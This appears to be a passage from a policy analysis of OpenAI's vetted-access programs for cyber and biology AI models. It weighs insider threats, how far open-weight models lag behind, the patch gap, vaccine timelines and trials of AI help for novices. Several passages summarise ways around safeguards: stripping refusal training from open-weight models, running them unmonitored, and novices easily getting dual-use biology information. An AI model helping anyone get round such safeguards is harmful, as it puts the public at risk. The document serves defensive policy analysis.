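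- **Use a mainline model for the public service.** The ordinary terms allow this, but the classifiers might block the very sequences that a screening tool has to examine.

The first option suits forecasting, planning and vaccine design, where GPT-Rosalind's work can be finished before anyone else uses the result. It is much less suitable for a screening service, which has to assess unfamiliar orders every day. It partly suits the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which can connect GPT-Rosalind to a protein-engineering platform for its own scientists but, under the published rule, couldn't let outside laboratories use the model through that platform.

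The internal-use rule on the help page is the only public rule that bears directly on sponsored tools. OpenAI may well agree different terms with each developer. During the preview, it required approved organisations to accept separate terms for the research beta. In its May launch post, it also spoke of helping to create "products and interventions", which suggests that some products will be allowed to use the model. A developer without a written exception should assume that the help page applies, and should settle the matter with OpenAI before building a service around GPT-Rosalind.

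OpenAI could grant a written exception that approves the finished tool as well as the company behind it, and that requires the developer to keep records of who uses the tool. An outbreak dashboard that shows everyone the same forecast needs few such conditions, but a tool that lets strangers ask open-ended questions about viruses needs so many that it might be simpler to refuse the exception.

### Dishonest insiders

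An employee who plans to misuse a model already has a key, permission and a plausible reason for asking, so most of the technical controls are useless against them. OpenAI has to rely on unusual patterns in their requests or people around them.

OpenAI's governance conditions for mainline biology access address this problem. They list a named insider-threat lead, reporting channels that may be anonymous, background checks, and "separation of duties for privileged roles", which means, for example, that the person who grants access isn't the only one who reviews its use. The cyber contract contains none of these requirements, although many large companies will have such controls anyway.

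The biology conditions work best in large institutions. In a laboratory of four people, the head may be both the model's main user and the person responsible for noticing misuse. Anonymous reporting also offers little protection there, because only three other people could have written the report.

OpenAI also depends on customers to describe their controls accurately. Both contracts let it ask for more documents after approval, but neither gives it the right to inspect the customer's premises or records. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often it checks customers' descriptions, how many approved customers it has suspended for misuse, or how many reports of stolen accounts it has received. The removals it has acknowledged in the cyber program came from lapsed security settings or plans and from a fault in its own verification. Outsiders can't tell whether nobody has seriously misused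 either program or OpenAI has quietly removed people who did.

### After the answer leaves OpenAI's systems

All of these controls apply to an account. Once a model has written an attack, the user can copy it to a computer that OpenAI can't monitor, and closing the account only prevents further requests. Defenders can still respond, because the attack has to reach its target over a network or through a device, and the software's maker can fix the flaw.

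OpenAI has even less control over a biological experiment. A researcher could get a correct answer in January, order materials in March and start work in May. By then, the default logs would be gone unless OpenAI had kept them beyond the usual maximum of 30 days. Even complete logs would not have raised suspicion if each request had looked like part of an approved project.

At that stage, only people near the work can stop it: biosafety officers, colleagues who notice an unapproved experiment, and suppliers who screen DNA orders. An independent researcher could buy the same security key as a university laboratory, but probably wouldn't have a biosafety officer.

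## Whether vetted access helps defenders more than attackers

Trusted access can do more good than harm even if some of these controls fail. OpenAI argues that defenders who get a strong model early should prevent more damage than attackers cause, whether the attackers get past the vetting or wait for a similar model that nobody controls. In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to equip trusted defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". It made much the same argument about biology in its June biodefense paper.

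The argument needs four premises, which OpenAI doesn't set out separately:

1. Approved defenders get the capability before attackers have an equal.
2. They turn it into working protection while they are still ahead.
3. Attackers can't get the capability through the gate in the meantime.
4. The protection still works after attackers catch up.

If any of these is false, an early start may not help defenders much. Suppose a company finds a flaw in January and writes the fix in March, but its customers don't install it until December. If attackers find the same flaw in July, those customers are exposed for five months.

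### A lead of about six months in cybersecurity

OpenAI's approved customers get its strongest cyber models before anyone else outside the company. How long they stay ahead of attackers depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up, because a criminal can download one, remove its refusal training and run it without monitoring.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026, bases that estimate on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Astra was well ahead at 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the estimate could easily be off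 by a month or two.

AISI found similar results in its own tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the earlier GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. It estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February.

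The gap has not obviously shrunk since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model whose weights came out in November performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

Z.ai's own figures look more alarming. GLM-5.3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws on a benchmark called CyberGym, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. But developers tend to publish the tests on which their models do well, so the independent estimates are probably more reliable.

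If the gap stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model will match Astra in about March or April 2027. By then, a company that got GPT-6 Cyber in early November will have used it for four or five months, and a water utility still waiting for approval will have had less time with it. OpenAI wants recipients to use its billion dollars of Daybreak credits by early March, which fits this timetable.

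### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Most of OpenAI's published results are about finding flaws. Besides the V8 flaws that Google fixed, OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in an operating system kernel. At the time, OpenAI was still working with the maintainers to disclose and fix them. GPT-6 Cyber has since found hundreds of previously unknown Linux flaws that also need to be disclosed and fixed.

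Finding a flaw is an achievement, but the flaw remains a risk until the fix is installed on the affected machines. OpenAI's figures for open-source software cover only part of this process. They include Patch the Planet, a project in which the security company Trail of Bits checks the models' findings and helps write the fixes. The table uses the totals from OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program's web page.

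| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Issues identified, with 65 projects under review | 1,885 |
| Patches produced | 661 |
| Patches accepted by the projects' maintainers | 458 |
| Accepted patches in a released version | No figure from OpenAI |
| Patches installed by users | No figure from OpenAI |

Maintainers have accepted about 69% of the patches, which suggests most of them are good. There are only 24% as many accepted patches as issues, but that comparison is a little unfair because some issues may turn out to be harmless or duplicates, one patch can fix several, and others are presumably still in progress.

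Counting installed patches would be hard for OpenAI, since many open-source projects don't know who uses their code. It could still count how many of the 458 are in a released version and check how long a few large users take to update.

The clearest public example of the whole process, from finding flaws to shipping fixes, comes from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla then shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Later, Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

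This is good evidence that early access can help defenders a lot. But Mozilla has experienced security engineers, and its browser normally updates itself. A hospital with old equipment has neither advantage. It may have to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix, and then for a quiet night when it can switch the machine off to install it.

### How a fix can help an attacker

Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. They can compare the old code with the new and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Security experts call the time between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take considerable skill.

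Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could develop attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built web pages that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited them. It compromised six recent versions of the browser without human help, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Lee ran the test offline and couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

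Stronger closed models can do this too. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It did the same for 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches, without source code to compare.

When an approved defender finds a flaw and publishes a fix, anyone slow to install it can briefly be less safe than when nobody knew about the flaw. The effect is worse if defenders publish hundreds of fixes at once. Flaws are still worth fixing, since attackers will soon have models that find them anyway, but as defenders find flaws faster, users need to install the fixes faster too.

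Attackers can learn about flaws from leaks as well as from fixes. In October, somebody leaked details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, before fixes were available, and the developers had to schedule emergency updates (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026)). Every extra flaw in the disclosure process is another that maintainers must keep secret until it's fixed.

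jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a software developer's blog post, argues that AI has made it feasible to find and fix flaws across the industry, and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes". The evidence so far supports this. OpenAI's guided training for water systems and local governments may therefore prevent more attacks per dollar than another month of bug-hunting by experts.

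### Why defenders have to keep searching

A fix for a software flaw usually lasts, but it doesn't keep the rest of the program safe. For example, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 severe flaws in Firefox after Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had already examined the browser.

Some of those flaws may be in new code, and the searches weren't designed to be compared. But the sequence suggests that a defender who gets early access once will be protected mainly against attackers whose models are no stronger than the one the defender used. When a better open-weight model is released, it may find flaws that the defender's older model missed.

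Defenders can keep their advantage if they get early access to each new generation of models and use it. A large browser maker can do this, but a volunteer with a six-month grant of credits probably can't, so OpenAI would need to continue its subsidies in some form after March.

### Why biology is slower

Developing a vaccine requires physical work that a software fix doesn't. AI can speed up the design and the paperwork, but not the work with cells, animals and patients.

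CEPI's 100-day goal is much faster than anyone has managed. The first Covid-19 vaccine to be authorised after full-scale trials took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, with enormous funding and years of earlier research on related viruses. The first Ebola vaccine approved in the United States took far longer. Scientists had shown by 2005 that it protected monkeys, but it wasn't approved until December 2019.

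Suppose approved defenders have a lead of 180 days, and start work on the first day.

| Defence | Time needed | Result when the lead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Software fix, written and installed in four weeks | 28 days | Ready with 152 days to spare |
| Vaccine at CEPI's target speed | 100 days | Ready with 80 days to spare |
| Vaccine at the speed of the first Covid-19 vaccine | 326 days | 146 days late |
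| Fix for a device that its owner updates once a year | Up to 365 days | Up to 185 days late |
| Vaccine that takes five years | 1,825 days | About four and a half years late |

The comparison understates the delay for vaccines, because CEPI's 100 days begin when someone recognises a new pandemic threat, which is usually after the outbreak has started. A programmer can look for flaws before an attack, but a vaccine developer doesn't know which of many possible pathogens an attacker will choose. Developers can prepare vaccine designs for families of viruses, and a good AI model might help with that, but they would still have to finish a vaccine for the specific virus after the outbreak began.

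On the other hand, an attacker who gets a model on day 180 still has to do the laboratory work to make a weapon. If that takes another six months, defenders have about 360 days in total, just enough to develop a vaccine as quickly as the first Covid-19 vaccines, if they happened to choose the right pathogen.

A short head start is more useful for screening DNA orders, because screening needs no clinical trials. It can also stop an order even if nobody knows what the customer planned to do with it. If GPT-Rosalind helps Fourth Eon catch disguised sequences, DNA suppliers could install the improvement within weeks, though a customer could still order from a supplier that doesn't screen.

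Early detection could also help sooner than a vaccine. In its biodefense paper, OpenAI suggests using AI with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, instead of testing for one known germ. Finding an outbreak earlier lets vaccine developers start their 100 days sooner, when fewer people are infected. If cases double every week, health officials who notice three weeks earlier begin with an eighth as many. Better masks and cleaner indoor air can also help before a vaccine is ready, since they work against many pathogens, including unidentified ones.

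These are reasons to expect a benefit, but the partners in Rosalind Biodefense haven't published any outcomes yet. Biodefense therefore has no public counterpart to the 458 accepted patches.

### How much AI has helped novices in the laboratory

Laboratory work also holds attackers back, and researchers have tested how much AI helps novices do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial at the time, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

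Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to complete tasks that model how someone makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and scientists use it in gene therapy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or lessons beyond safety and AI training. They had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

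| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how many people finished the core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step. Pooling the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

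So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The result makes an enormous effect from those models unlikely, but it doesn't prove that AI doesn't help.

Part of the trouble was that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a novice doesn't know enough to notice the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn how to handle cells by watching somebody do it.

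A second study found a much larger effect, but on work at a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 10 people without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one. They compared answers with and without AI on eight sets of problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

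Novices using chatbots beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is better than a virologist with the same chatbot. The models often did better alone than with the novices' help.

The two studies' findings are fairly consistent. AI helped novices a great deal with answering difficult questions, but much less with carrying out the procedures. Smaller trials are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found notable help with planning to acquire biological weapons in its 2025 tests, but earlier studies of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants.

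All these results are old by AI standards. Participants in the laboratory trial used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Models now have more virology knowledge and can work on long tasks as agents, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial with Astra would be expensive, but OpenAI would learn more about the risk from novices than it would from another multiple-choice test.

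The laboratory trial gives some support for vetted access in biology. Experienced scientists can spot a wrong reagent and ask better questions, so they probably get more out of the same model than novices do. Most experts are not attackers, so this favours defenders overall, although a rare malicious expert would still be dangerous.

### Ways around the gate

Attackers might gain access through a stolen or fraudulent account, but many won't need to. A criminal who can carry out an attack with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has little reason to steal a security key. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older closed models it matched.

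Safeguards on mainline models did little to stop the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use biological information. The figure covers several companies' models from 2025, and OpenAI has since made its safeguards stricter, so it is mainly a warning about how quickly safeguards that look solid can turn out to have gaps.

Epoch has estimated the open-weight gap for cyber, but there is no comparably careful estimate for biology. The closest is from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, which judged GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI also found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

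*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind across general benchmarks on 3 December. If the gap in biology is similar, some open-weight model probably matches GPT-5.5's biology knowledge by now. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did only a little better than GPT-5.5 on most of OpenAI's risk tests, so vetting access to that older model may already protect less than it did in June. The same argument does not apply to the newer GPT-6 Rosalind.

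Some open-weight developers have started to copy the method. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, Axios reported. That is enough time to fix some urgent browser flaws, but far too little for a power company to test and install updates.

### Who should get these models

People who favour wider release argue that restrictions mostly inconvenience honest users. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, interpreted a June warning from the Five Eyes' cybersecurity agencies to mean that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking tools to benign users (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). If attackers have the tools anyway, refusing them to defenders does harm without any offsetting benefit. Open-weight models also let defenders keep sensitive data in-house, as Hugging Face did in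 July.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, went further, writing earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He noted that GLM-5.3 had reached that level and that little had changed in the month after its release. A run of critical flaws in widely used software, including the ones in PHP, then emerged in what some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and turbulent period.

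He is right that the worst predictions haven't come true. But a couple of months is a short test, and maintainers may have coped partly because some had early access to better models.

Those who favour tighter limits stress how bad a leak could be. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expected "chaos". Anthropic gave a similar warning when it launched Project Glasswing with a small group of partners. A small group is easier to watch, and Mozilla's results show that a few well-chosen partners can protect hundreds of millions of people.

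The case for tight limits is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can usually restore its computers after an attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread. Vaccines also take so long to develop that giving thousands more users access would do little to speed them up, while any one of those users might be dangerous.

OpenAI's middle course has support from outside the company. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, calls the general idea "differential access". It describes a range of approaches, from promoting wide access to denying it by default, and argues that developers should give essential defenders priority even when a capability is too dangerous to share widely. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can use the closed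 ones, though it doesn't endorse a particular access program.

The weakness of this position is that defenders' time to prepare runs out. OpenAI should therefore relax its restrictions on an older cyber model once independent tests show that an open-weight model matches it. Epoch estimates that an open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 by October. Continuing to refuse a freelance tester's requests on such a model would stop only attackers who don't switch to the open-weight one.

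OpenAI should be slower to apply the same rule in biology. Its safeguards may still stop a novice who would struggle to set up an open-weight model, and a mistake could do far more harm. It could apply the rule first to harmless and mildly sensitive questions, which would help the virologist in Taiwan, and keep detailed help with dangerous pathogens limited to vetted users even after an open-weight model can provide it.
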